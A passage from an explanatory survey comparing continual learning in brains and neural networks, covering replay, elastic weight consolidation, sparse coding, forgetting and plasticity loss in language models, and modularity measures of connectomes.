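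A separate classifier measured forgetting by identifying the digits in the autoencoder's reconstructions of test images. Its accuracy was 89.71 per cent when the autoencoder was trained with replay, 67.75 per cent without replay, and 95.55 per cent when the autoencoder was trained on all ten digits at once. This tests whether the reconstructed digits are still recognisable, which is easier than requiring the network to classify them itself.

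Jun and colleagues say that their method needs no stored replay buffer, but their Hopfield network stores examples in compressed form, and they adjusted it to recall individual memories. Stored and generated replay therefore overlap. A method can keep whole images, keep short codes from which it rebuilds the images, or keep only the weights of a generator. Language models can also generate replay by writing their own practice text. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues instead added an offline phase modelled on sleep, in which a local learning rule changes the network's weights.

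Replay mechanisms in brains and networks are similar mainly in their timing. Both reactivate earlier experience between periods of new learning, but most networks learn from replayed examples by backpropagation, which brains probably do not use. Animal replay also reproduces past experience less exactly than stored examples do. Rats replay routes that lead to rewards more often than others, and sometimes replay shortcuts they have never taken. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that replaying some experiences more often lets a rare but important event, such as meeting an aggressive dog, have more influence than its frequency would give it. Engineers can do the same with a network's examples, but they first have to decide which ones are important.

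### Protected connections

Many synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from the receiving neuron. Researchers can use microscopes to follow individual spines in living mice for months. When a mouse learns a new movement, new spines appear. Most soon vanish, but a small fraction persist. Many spines that formed early in life also last for most of the animal's life. These persistent spines might hold lasting memories, but their survival alone does not show what they store.

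A synapse can also become more stable without any visible change. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2024) distinguishes this process, called synaptic consolidation, from systems consolidation, the transfer of a memory from one part of the brain to another. In theoretical models of synaptic consolidation, each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds, so the same synapse can be easy to change at one time and rigid at another. Such models keep memories for longer and reproduce some features of real forgetting.

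Sleep seems to mostly weaken synapses that are already weak and relatively spare strong ones. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* (Werne, Chadwick and Seriès, 2026) cites experiments that found this pattern in sensory and motor cortex. Its model of fear learning applies a simple version of the rule to part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. In the model, weak synapses disappear overnight, while strong ones settle at a standard strength. Werne and colleagues chose the equation for this rule because it fits the general pattern, and they do not claim that synapses follow it.

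The best-known network counterpart is elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the method records the value of every weight and estimates how much each one matters to A. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A, estimated from how much a small change in the weight alters the network's output probabilities on that task. The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty protects what the network learned on A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

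Suppose two weights both equal 1 at the end of task A, and the loss on task B is lowest when both equal 3. Let each weight θ contribute ½(θ − 3)² to the loss on B, and set λ to 1. One weight is important to A, with F = 9, and the other is not, with F = 0.25.

| | Important weight (F = 9) | Unimportant weight (F = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on task B from moving all the way to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for moving all the way to 3 | 18 | 0.5 |
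| Value with the lowest total loss | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Share of the wanted change that takes place | 10% | 80% |

The third row comes from setting the slope of the total loss to zero, which gives θ = 1 + 2/(1 + λF). Task B therefore has to rely mainly on weights that A does not need. If nearly every weight matters to A, the network must either forget some of A or learn B badly. In tests on standard image datasets, *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Zou, Zang and Ji, 2025) found that elastic weight consolidation and a related method, Synaptic Intelligence, reduced forgetting but made networks worse at learning new tasks.

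The formula also penalizes changes to each weight separately. Two weights might be able to change together without disrupting old learning, because their effects cancel out. The formula doesn't account for this, so it may protect both more than necessary.

Both forms of protection make some connections harder to change than others, but their mechanisms are similar only in that broad sense. Elastic weight consolidation protects a weight according to its importance, whereas the sleep experiments divide synapses by strength. Strength and importance can differ, since a large weight may be unimportant if its input never varies, and a small weight may determine the output when two options are nearly tied. There is also no evidence that a synapse receives anything like Fᵢ, which depends on how the output of the whole network would change if the weight changed.

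Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar propose a different protection, which is to control what enters long-term memory. In their model, each experience produces a candidate pattern of changes to the synapses, and a short-term store accepts these changes freely. A long-term store changes only if the pattern matches what the short-term store has already learned. This usually keeps out one-off noise but lets in patterns that recur. Fruit flies behave somewhat like this, as they form long-term memories of an odour and its outcome after repeated pairings but not after a single one. The long-term store may miss some early occurrences of a useful pattern, although the short-term store still holds a trace of them.

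### Separate storage

The hippocampus reduces interference by using few neurons for each memory. According to O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, hippocampal areas have much sparser firing than neocortical ones, and sparser activity leads to less overlap. If two unrelated memories each activate a random fraction a of N neurons, they share on average

a² · N

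neurons. Among 1,000 neurons with a quarter active at a time, each memory uses 250 and the two share about 62. If only 4 per cent are active, as in the hippocampus of Werne and colleagues' model, each memory uses 40 and they share between one and two. New learning then changes very few of the connections on which the old memory depends. Rodents can keep separate hippocampal maps of more than ten environments, as Kumaran and colleagues report, although a separate map does not prove that sparse firing is what prevents interference.

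This separation makes it hard to learn what different memories have in common. In complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex learns this shared structure using denser, overlapping representations. But the division is not strict. People who learn that A goes with B and B goes with C can often work out soon afterwards that A and C are linked, and the hippocampus is involved in this inference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it can reactivate two separate memories at once and combine them during recall, which would allow some transfer between memories that are stored separately.

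The fruit fly's system for smell is small enough to show how sparse storage could work in a complete circuit. Zou and colleagues describe about 50 types of input neuron that feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from around six neurons. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active Kenyon cells, so about 5 per cent fire for any odour. Learning changes the connections from Kenyon cells to the output neurons that select an action.

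Zou and colleagues simulated this circuit as it learned ten odours, two at a time. Accuracy stayed high with the Kenyon cells and fell sharply without them, whether or not the learning rule protected old weights. Adding Kenyon cells reduced forgetting up to about 40 per input type, close to the real ratio. Sparser activity also reduced forgetting but made new odours harder to learn.

One reason is geometric. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on an old task and a new one, then a small step of size η that improves task B changes the loss on A by approximately

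−η · (g_A · g_B)

Learning task B improves performance on task A if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and does neither if they are perpendicular. Zou and colleagues found that adding Kenyon cells brought the gradients of early and late tasks closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference but also limits how much learning a new task can improve performance on old ones.

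They also attached a larger version of the circuit to a standard image-recognition network. With ordinary gradient descent, the circuit raised accuracy by 22 per cent on one set of images, 25 per cent on another and 7 per cent on a third. The image-recognition network was already trained and its weights were fixed, so forgetting could occur only in the final connections. The simulated odours were random patterns with added noise, and the learning rules came from machine learning because the fly's own rule is still uncertain. These results show that the wiring can reduce forgetting under favourable conditions, but not how much it does so in a live fly.

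Parameter isolation separates tasks more strictly. A network can reserve some of its weights for task A, freeze them when A is finished, and use others for B. It can free up weights by pruning those A hardly uses, or add new units with new weights. Because A's weights are frozen, training on B cannot damage performance on A, as long as the network uses the right weights for A. Some designs also feed the outputs of A's units into B's units, so old learning can help with the new task, but learning B can never improve performance on A.

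In the fly circuit, each odour activates about 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 5 per cent. Under strict separation, with no cells shared between odours, the circuit would be full after 20 odours. If the sets are random and can overlap, the number of possible sets is enormous, and two odours share only about five cells on average. This overlap causes a small amount of interference, which grows as memories accumulate and is worse for similar odours, since they activate more of the same cells.

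Sparse coding and parameter isolation both give different memories mostly different connections, but they assign those connections differently. In the fly, the odour determines which cells fire, and the same cell takes part in many memories. In a network with reserved weights, the designer's division of the training data into tasks determines which weights are used. The task labels could make reserved weights useful to someone interpreting the network. A sparse code has no such labels, and its cells may respond to many unrelated things.

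### Knowing where one task ends

Several network methods work only if something tells the network that a task has finished:

| Network method | What it needs when the task changes |
|---|---|
| Replay from a continuously updated store of examples | Nothing |
| Jun and colleagues' replay from compressed codes | A signal to store codes from the stage that has just ended |
| Elastic weight consolidation | A signal to record the old weights and estimate their importance |
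| Reserved or added weights | A signal to freeze the old weights and, usually, the identity of the task at test time |
| Fly-like sparse coding with ordinary gradient descent | Nothing |

Jun and colleagues describe their method as needing no explicit task labels. The network does not receive the task's name, but its training still follows known stages. Elastic weight consolidation, in its basic form, also requires known stages, because it needs a signal that a task has ended. If that signal comes halfway through task A, the penalty will pull the weights towards values that had not yet solved the task.

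In ordinary life, nobody tells an animal when its task has changed, and Holton and colleagues did not tell people when the rule changed in their plant task. Brains must therefore either learn without task boundaries or detect them. Sparse coding and the recall test proposed by Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar need no boundaries, since they treat experience as one continuous stream. Beukers and colleagues suggested that people start a new representation when their predictions suddenly fail, in which case surprise would mark the boundary.

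## Judging continual learning in large language models

People, like networks, overwrite old rules, as the plant task showed, and the evidence about networks comes mostly from small ones that began with random weights. Both points weaken the contrast that people still often draw between forgetful networks and retentive brains. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to motivate its survey of language models, describing a human brain that learns new things without catastrophically forgetting old skills.

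A large language model learns very differently. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast amount of text. Developers then post-train it in several stages, for example to make it follow instructions or reason step by step. Every stage changes the weights, which developers usually freeze before releasing the model.

A large language model can fail at continual learning in three separate ways. It can forget, meaning that a weight update damages an ability it had before. It can lose plasticity, meaning that long training leaves it less able to learn from further training. And if its weights are frozen, it can fail to carry a lesson from one conversation into the next. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting only because it also stops the model from learning anything lasting from its users.

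### Counting what a model forgets

Average test scores can hide a lot of forgetting. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before a training stage and 780 afterwards. Its average has fallen by only 2 points, but it may now fail 90 questions it used to get right and pass 70 it used to get wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. It would count the 90 as forgetting and the 70 as backward transfer, which is improvement on earlier material due to later training. The paper argues that the two should not cancel out, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

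Their tests are multiple-choice, so some answers change through luck. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as lucky ones, and a model with accuracy a owes (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its score to luck. The share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

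Corrected forgetting is the observed share minus F_chance, or zero if the difference is negative. In the example above, with four options, F_chance is 0.20/3 × 0.22, or about 1.5 per cent, so forgetting falls from 9 to 7.5 per cent. The correction for backward transfer is the same, so backward transfer falls from 7 to 5.5 per cent.

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the correction with a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80 to 70 per cent, and they report that it reduces forgetting from 10 per cent to about 6. This does not seem to follow from their formula. If the model got no question right that it had previously got wrong, the formula subtracts 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2 percentage points, which leaves 8 per cent.

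The correction for luck is also probably too small. It assumes that a question the model guessed before training is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards, but many of the gaps in a model's knowledge will usually be the same both times. Suppose a model does not change at all, and that it knows 73.3 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest afresh on each test, for a score of 80 per cent. About 5 per cent of its answers will go from right to wrong by luck, but the formula subtracts only 1.3 per cent, so the model appears to have forgotten 3.7 per cent of the test.

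Real models seem to guess less randomly than this. INTELLECT-2, which apparently hardly changed in its last round of training, had a corrected forgetting score of only 1.3 per cent. Still, the effect of chance that remains after the correction is larger for a model that knows half the answers than for one that knows three quarters, so it could explain part of any advantage that large models have.

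### Forgetting by training stage and model size

Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows corrected forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). The main figure is a percentage of all questions. The figure in brackets is a percentage of what the model knew beforehand, calculated by dividing the main figure by Harmon and colleagues' estimate of that knowledge.

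| Training stage | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8 (13) | 7.6 (13) | 8.0 (11) | 6.4 (9) |
| Instruction tuning of the general model | 8.5 (17) | 8.2 (14) | 8.0 (11) | 6.7 (9) |
| Instruction tuning of the code model | 13.0 (27) | 10.9 (19) | 8.9 (13) | 8.4 (12) |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | Not tested | 7.7 (12) | 5.3 (7) | 3.9 (5) |

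Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less. Their main figures for further pretraining on code don't clearly support this, because forgetting rises with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then falls. But larger models also have more to forget, and forgetting as a share of prior knowledge shrinks with size in every row.

Instruction tuning of the general model also improved more answers than it worsened at every model size. The gains were largest in mathematics, at 16 to 19 per cent of questions. The losses were large in the culture category, at 12 to 17 per cent, but that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

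Reasoning training on large datasets gave much less consistent results. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a broad mix of subjects forgot how to answer 2.9 per cent of the test questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics forgot how to answer 28.8 per cent, more than half of those it had previously answered correctly. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences.

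Models sometimes retain knowledge they appear to have forgotten. Those trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, where the marking software could not find it. When the researchers showed these models worked examples of the expected format, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on language models, cites several studies in which a network's internal representations still held information about an old task after its performance had dropped. Retraining only the output layers could often restore the old skill. Interpretability researchers may therefore be wrong to infer from bad answers that a model has lost knowledge.

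Developers also chose to release these models, and they would be unlikely to release one that had collapsed. Harmon and colleagues list several earlier studies in which fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks led to severe forgetting. Their own results show that careful developers can limit forgetting to low or moderate levels, but not that a language model trained without precautions is safe from it.

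### What scale and pretraining contribute

The idea that larger networks forget less became prominent through work on images. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, 2022) pretrained networks on about 14 million pictures, then taught them to classify five kinds of object, followed by five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 per cent accuracy on the first set, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a per cent. In an earlier study, a network that started from random weights lost nearly 40 per cent on tasks of this kind.

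Larger networks forgot less only if they were pretrained. When trained from scratch, large networks forgot roughly as much as small ones. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger pretrained networks represented different classes of object in directions closer to perpendicular. In the plant task, networks that used perpendicular planes for their two rules avoided interference, so the same geometry may partly explain why larger pretrained networks forgot less.

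Harmon and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger language models, though they compared existing models and did not control how developers had trained them. They also cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which forgetting got worse with size. Larger models seem to forget less in most settings, but this is not guaranteed.

In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues also found that forgetting decreased as pretraining went on in every network they studied, and they saw no sign that a network could be pretrained too much. More recent experiments show that small language models can be pretrained too much.

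### Replay from a model's own text

A language model can produce text that resembles its training data, so it can supply its own material for replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, freeze a copy of the model before new training begins and let the copy generate text. They then train the model to minimise

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new material, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the version that worked best, L_replay is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the frozen copy. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights, whereas L_replay allows any weight to change as long as the model's predictions on old material stay the same.

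The researchers first taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do a variant of addition, one task after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it replayed samples it had generated itself. They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on general educational text and fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replaying self-generated text preserved the old knowledge just as well as replaying the real pretraining data.

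In their largest test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with about a billion parameters, to write code for designing computer chips. They did not have its original training data, but when they gave it only the marker that normally opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a retelling of Cinderella. Penalising changes on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge.

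Kumaran and colleagues suggested that the neocortex might rehearse its general knowledge. Marek and colleagues' strategy is closer to this than replay from stored examples is. They show that it works in a language model, which makes the suggestion more plausible but is not evidence that the neocortex does the same.

Replay failed to prevent forgetting when a model had little capacity left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. They pretrained one model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power, and another on 17,000 (100 billion tokens for 6 million parameters). They then trained both models on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to what the models had already learned. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained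 one could improve only by getting worse at English.

Two further comparisons support the explanation that capacity was the limit. A model with 6 million parameters forgot more when the researchers pretrained it for longer. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. The image networks in the 2022 study may have had plenty of unused capacity, which would explain why longer pretraining only helped them.

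The result could matter because developers pretrain some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. But Marek and colleagues inferred how full a model was from its size and loss rather than measuring the information it stored. Apart from the 205-million-parameter model and Llama, their models had at most 46 million parameters. Most of the experiments added just one new task, and a long series of tasks might use up the spare capacity of a larger model too.

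Replay also takes computing time, although it allows faster training. Marek and colleagues could reduce forgetting without it by taking smaller steps in gradient descent, but then training needed many more steps. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained models on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. They found that a little replay was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but a lot of replay was a worse one. In *Mix Early, Forget Less*, models also forgot less in later training if a few per cent of their pretraining data had come from the relevant subject.

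This success is inconvenient for interpretability because step 4 of the argument depends on parts of the network specialising, which a penalty on predictions does not require. Marek and colleagues did not look for specialised parts, so some may have formed anyway.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning, whether or not it keeps what it already knows. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks classified up to 88 per cent of test pictures correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

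In another experiment, a network learned 100 classes of picture, five at a time, and kept practising the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive, and the activity of the units had become less varied.

A penalty on large weights often prevented the decline, and so did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random starting values. Loss of plasticity is therefore not inherent in artificial networks, but ordinary gradient descent does not prevent it. None of these networks was a language model, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much.

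Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, object that experiments like these switch tasks abruptly, while the world mostly changes gradually. The word "sick", for example, came to mean "cool" while people went on using the old meaning. When Liu and Mou made the transitions gradual, for instance by replacing the old task's examples with new ones a few at a time, networks kept much more of their plasticity. Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best set of weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network stuck with a poor solution.

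In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that models can lose plasticity without abrupt changes. They trained eight language models, with 5 to 314 million parameters, on a repeating cycle of eight languages with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a new copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

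The researchers then trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these also lost plasticity. The model with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens to become a slower learner than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt changes seem to speed up the decline, but long training can cause it without them, so both groups may be partly right.

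Larger models lasted longer. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was approximately

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. Doubling the size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so it never catches up with the added size. Extended far beyond the models tested, the formula puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite one study of larger models that fits these figures. It found that models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and found no consistent problem in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion.

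The formula predicts when the decline begins, not when a model stops being useful. The decline was small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it. The researchers do not know its cause. Inactive units, large weights and unusual patterns of attention each appeared in some of the declining models, but none did so consistently. For example, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a continuing rise in inactive units.

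It is unclear how brains avoid the same problem. The pattern of neurons that responds to a familiar thing can change gradually, which neuroscientists call representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) proposes that drift might occur because some processes keep the brain able to learn while others preserve its memories. If so, researchers interpreting a good continual learner should expect its representations to keep changing even while its behaviour stays the same.

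### Carrying a lesson from one conversation to the next

A language model can learn within a conversation without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user explains a new notation, the explanation stays in the model's context (the text it can use when producing its next answer), and the model can apply the notation straight away. A new conversation starts without that text, so the user has to explain the notation again. Many chat services reduce this problem by letting the model write notes that it will receive in later conversations.

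A model with notes is a little like HM, the patient who could barely form new memories, with a notebook. The notebook could have told him what had happened yesterday, though he would have had to read it again each day. Human memory usually works differently, because reading and thinking change the brain that does them. The available methods correspond only loosely to parts of human memory:

| Method | Where the lesson is kept | Closest human counterpart | Important difference |
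|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The current text | Working memory | The exact words remain available until the text is removed |
| Written notes | A separate text file | A diary | Reading a note does not change the model's weights |
| Retrieval of documents | A searchable store | Recalling a past event | The document comes back unchanged |
| Distillation into weights | The network's weights | Moving memories from hippocampus to neocortex | It takes a separate round of training |

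Distillation trains a model to answer without a text the way it would if the text were in its context. This gets around the limit on how much a model can read at once, but it updates the weights, so the risks of forgetting and loss of plasticity return. Notes and retrieved documents avoid those risks, but they can fail if the model leaves something important out of a note or doesn't find the right document.

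*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the greatest remaining weakness of language models is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will pick up another more quickly, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. The essay considers interference a much smaller problem than it used to be, because developers could not train models in so many different stages if each stage ruined what the model had learned in the last.

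That argument rules out catastrophic forgetting in successful models, but it does not rule out the loss of many individual facts, which Harmon and colleagues found. Interference and cumulative learning are also related problems. In the plant task, the people who most readily applied the old rule to new plants were also the ones who later lost it. A language model that relied more on old knowledge when learning new things might likewise risk losing more of that knowledge. The essay supports its ranking of the problems with examples, but does not measure how quickly people and models learn the same series of subjects.

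It is also uncertain how much has to change. The essay grants that notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough when combined, and that the main obstacle may be the cost of updating a model often or separately for each user. Alternatively, the problem may be the sharp division between context and weights. In brains, changes in synapses last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for events can work within a minute or over many years, so several kinds of memory operate over the same periods. A language model, by contrast, normally has one system for the current text and another for everything it learned in training.

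The choice between these approaches affects interpretability. Anyone can read a note, though how the model uses it remains hard to explain. Information stored in the weights is much harder to find, and if the weights kept changing during use, an explanation of the model's internal workings could become outdated.

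## Finding modules in patterns of connection

If a network's weights divided into modules, someone looking for a piece of stored knowledge could search one module instead of the whole network. The third step of the argument is that ordinary training puts no pressure on networks to form modules. Researchers can test this from the wiring alone, without knowing what any part does, and they can run much the same test on a brain.

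A structural module is usually defined as a part of a network with strong connections inside it and weak ones to the rest, but the definition sets no threshold for strong or weak. A score called modularity, or Q, measures how well a proposed division of the network into modules fits this definition.

### How Q scores a division

To calculate Q, researchers treat a brain or network as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. A good division of the nodes into modules has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce. Newman points out in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that simply looking for the division with the fewest edges between groups doesn't work, because putting every node into one group always leaves none.

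"Chance" here means a graph in which every node keeps its number of edges (its degree) but the edges run to random places. If the graph has L edges, two nodes with degrees k₁ and k₂ should share about k₁k₂/2L of them. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the resulting score as a sum over modules:

Q = Σ [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

Here l_s is the number of edges inside module s, and d_s is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the module, and the second is the share expected by chance.

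Two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges in total. Each triangle has three edges inside it, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. If each triangle is treated as a group, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Moving one of the two linked nodes into the other triangle's group lowers Q to 0.12. Putting all six nodes in a single group gives a Q of 0.

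A large graph has too many possible divisions to check one by one, so several of the studies below use the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own group, then keeps moving nodes between groups and merging groups as long as Q rises. It usually finds a good division, but not always the best one, and the result can vary from run to run.

### Why a score needs a baseline

*Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, the paper that introduced Q, gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with strong community structure. But a network without modules can also score above 0.3. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring and each has an edge to its two neighbours. Every node is in the same position as every other, so there are no modules to find. If we divide the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes, each arc contains 9 of the 100 edges and has a total degree of 20 out of 200. Q is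 then 10 × (0.09 − 0.01), or 0.8.

Random graphs can score well too, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, demonstrate. This may seem odd, because the formula already subtracts what chance would produce. But it subtracts the amount expected for a division chosen in advance, whereas an algorithm tries a huge number of divisions and keeps the one that chance happened to favour. A fair baseline runs the same search on many random graphs and asks how far above them the real one scores:

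z = (Q − average Q of the random graphs) / (their standard deviation)

The result also depends on which random graph is used for comparison. Suppose the circle has 1,000 nodes, each connected to its ten nearest neighbours. Dividing it into 20 equal arcs gives a score of 0.89. Shuffling the edges would lower the score a lot, so the circle would easily pass the test even though it has no boundaries. Comparison with an ordinary shuffle therefore can't distinguish modules from a general tendency of neighbours to connect, which brains have.

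### How resolution changes the modules

Maximising Q can also miss modules that are obvious to the eye. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, groups of nodes that all have edges to one another. Each clique has five nodes and a single edge to the next clique. Treating every clique as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging the cliques into pairs gives 0.888. With cliques of this size, keeping them separate gives the higher Q only if the ring has fewer than 22 cliques. Whether two cliques count as one module therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the graph.

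In a graph with L links, maximising Q may fail to separate modules that have fewer than about √(L/2) links inside them. A fruit fly's brain has 3.7 million links, which puts this threshold at roughly 1,360. A group of 50 neurons that all connected to one another would have only 1,225 links, so maximising Q could fail to separate it from other modules.

Researchers adjust for this with a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the chance term in Q. Values below 1 produce larger modules and values above 1 produce smaller ones. In *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026), the standard method recovered a ring of 50 five-node cliques only when γ was between 5 and 40. The researchers knew which setting was right because they had built the ring, but researchers studying a brain don't know its modules in advance.

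One way around the problem is to try many settings and trust only the modules that persist. *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes* did this for maps of the connections between brain regions in mice and flies. It tried values of γ from 0.5 to 2.5 and accepted a division if it stayed the same over a range of γ at least 0.2 wide. Several divisions may also be correct at once. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains* reports smaller modules inside larger ones in the human brain, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and a computer chip.

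The number of modules found can vary considerably, even for the worm's tiny nervous system. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* divides the worm's neurons and muscles into ten communities. *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* finds five clusters. According to the first paper, the boundaries depend on the algorithm and on an unavoidable, arbitrary threshold.

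### Modules in maps of the human brain

Maps of the human brain come from scanners and do not show individual neurons, so each node is a region or a small block of tissue. In a structural map, an edge is a bundle of nerve fibres inferred from the movement of water in the brain. In a functional map, an edge means that activity in two places tends to rise and fall together, which can happen without a direct connection.

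Functional maps score well above shuffled ones. *A Hybrid CPU-GPU Accelerated Framework for Fast Mapping of High-Resolution Human Brain* found an average Q of 0.81, nearly 14 standard deviations above random networks. It found between 46 and 52 modules at most thresholds for counting an edge, but only 22 at one threshold. *Young and old adult brains experience opposite effects of acute sleep restriction* compared its maps with 1,000 random ones. Every real map scored higher than every random one when γ was 1 or 1.25, and about 95 per cent of the real maps did when γ was 0.75.

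But these shuffles preserve the number of connections each node has but not their lengths, so they have the weakness that the ring exposed. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* replaced the usual baseline with one in which most connections are short because short connections use less wiring. Most of the modules it found had different members from the standard ones. Its method picks out groups with more long-distance connections than expected, whereas the standard method picks out densely connected groups. Human brain maps are clearly not random, but the modules found in them depend partly on which connections the researcher expects from geometry.

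### Modules in the fruit fly and the mouse

Electron microscopes can show individual neurons and synapses, which removes some of this uncertainty. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 130,000 neurons and millions of connections. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (Ódor, Papp and Deco, 2025) analysed a version with 124,891 neurons and 3.8 million links and found a Q of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for an earlier map of part of the fly's brain and 0.91 to 0.92 for human maps.

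These figures don't show that human brains are more modular than fly brains. A node is a neuron in the fly and a piece of tissue in the human. Neighbouring pieces of tissue are very likely to be linked, and the ring scored 0.8 only because its neighbours were linked. The two kinds of map also differ in size and in the number of links per node, both of which affect Q.

Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024), in *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, used a different method on a map of the central part of the fly's brain, with 32,272 neurons and 849,981 links. They imagined a walker that follows links at random from neuron to neuron, and grouped neurons among which the walker tends to stay for a while. This gave 67 modules. The walker spent 94 per cent of its time in the 21 busiest modules, which contained 90 per cent of the neurons.

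Two of the results suggest that these modules are more than a by-product of the method or of nearby neurons tending to connect. First, many modules stretch across large parts of the brain, and they overlap only modestly with groups based on position alone. Second, the modules were symmetrical across the two sides of the brain, even though the algorithm used no information about where neurons were. Fifteen of the 21 modules were each symmetrical, and the other six formed three mirror-image pairs with nearly matching connections. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same grouping on both sides.

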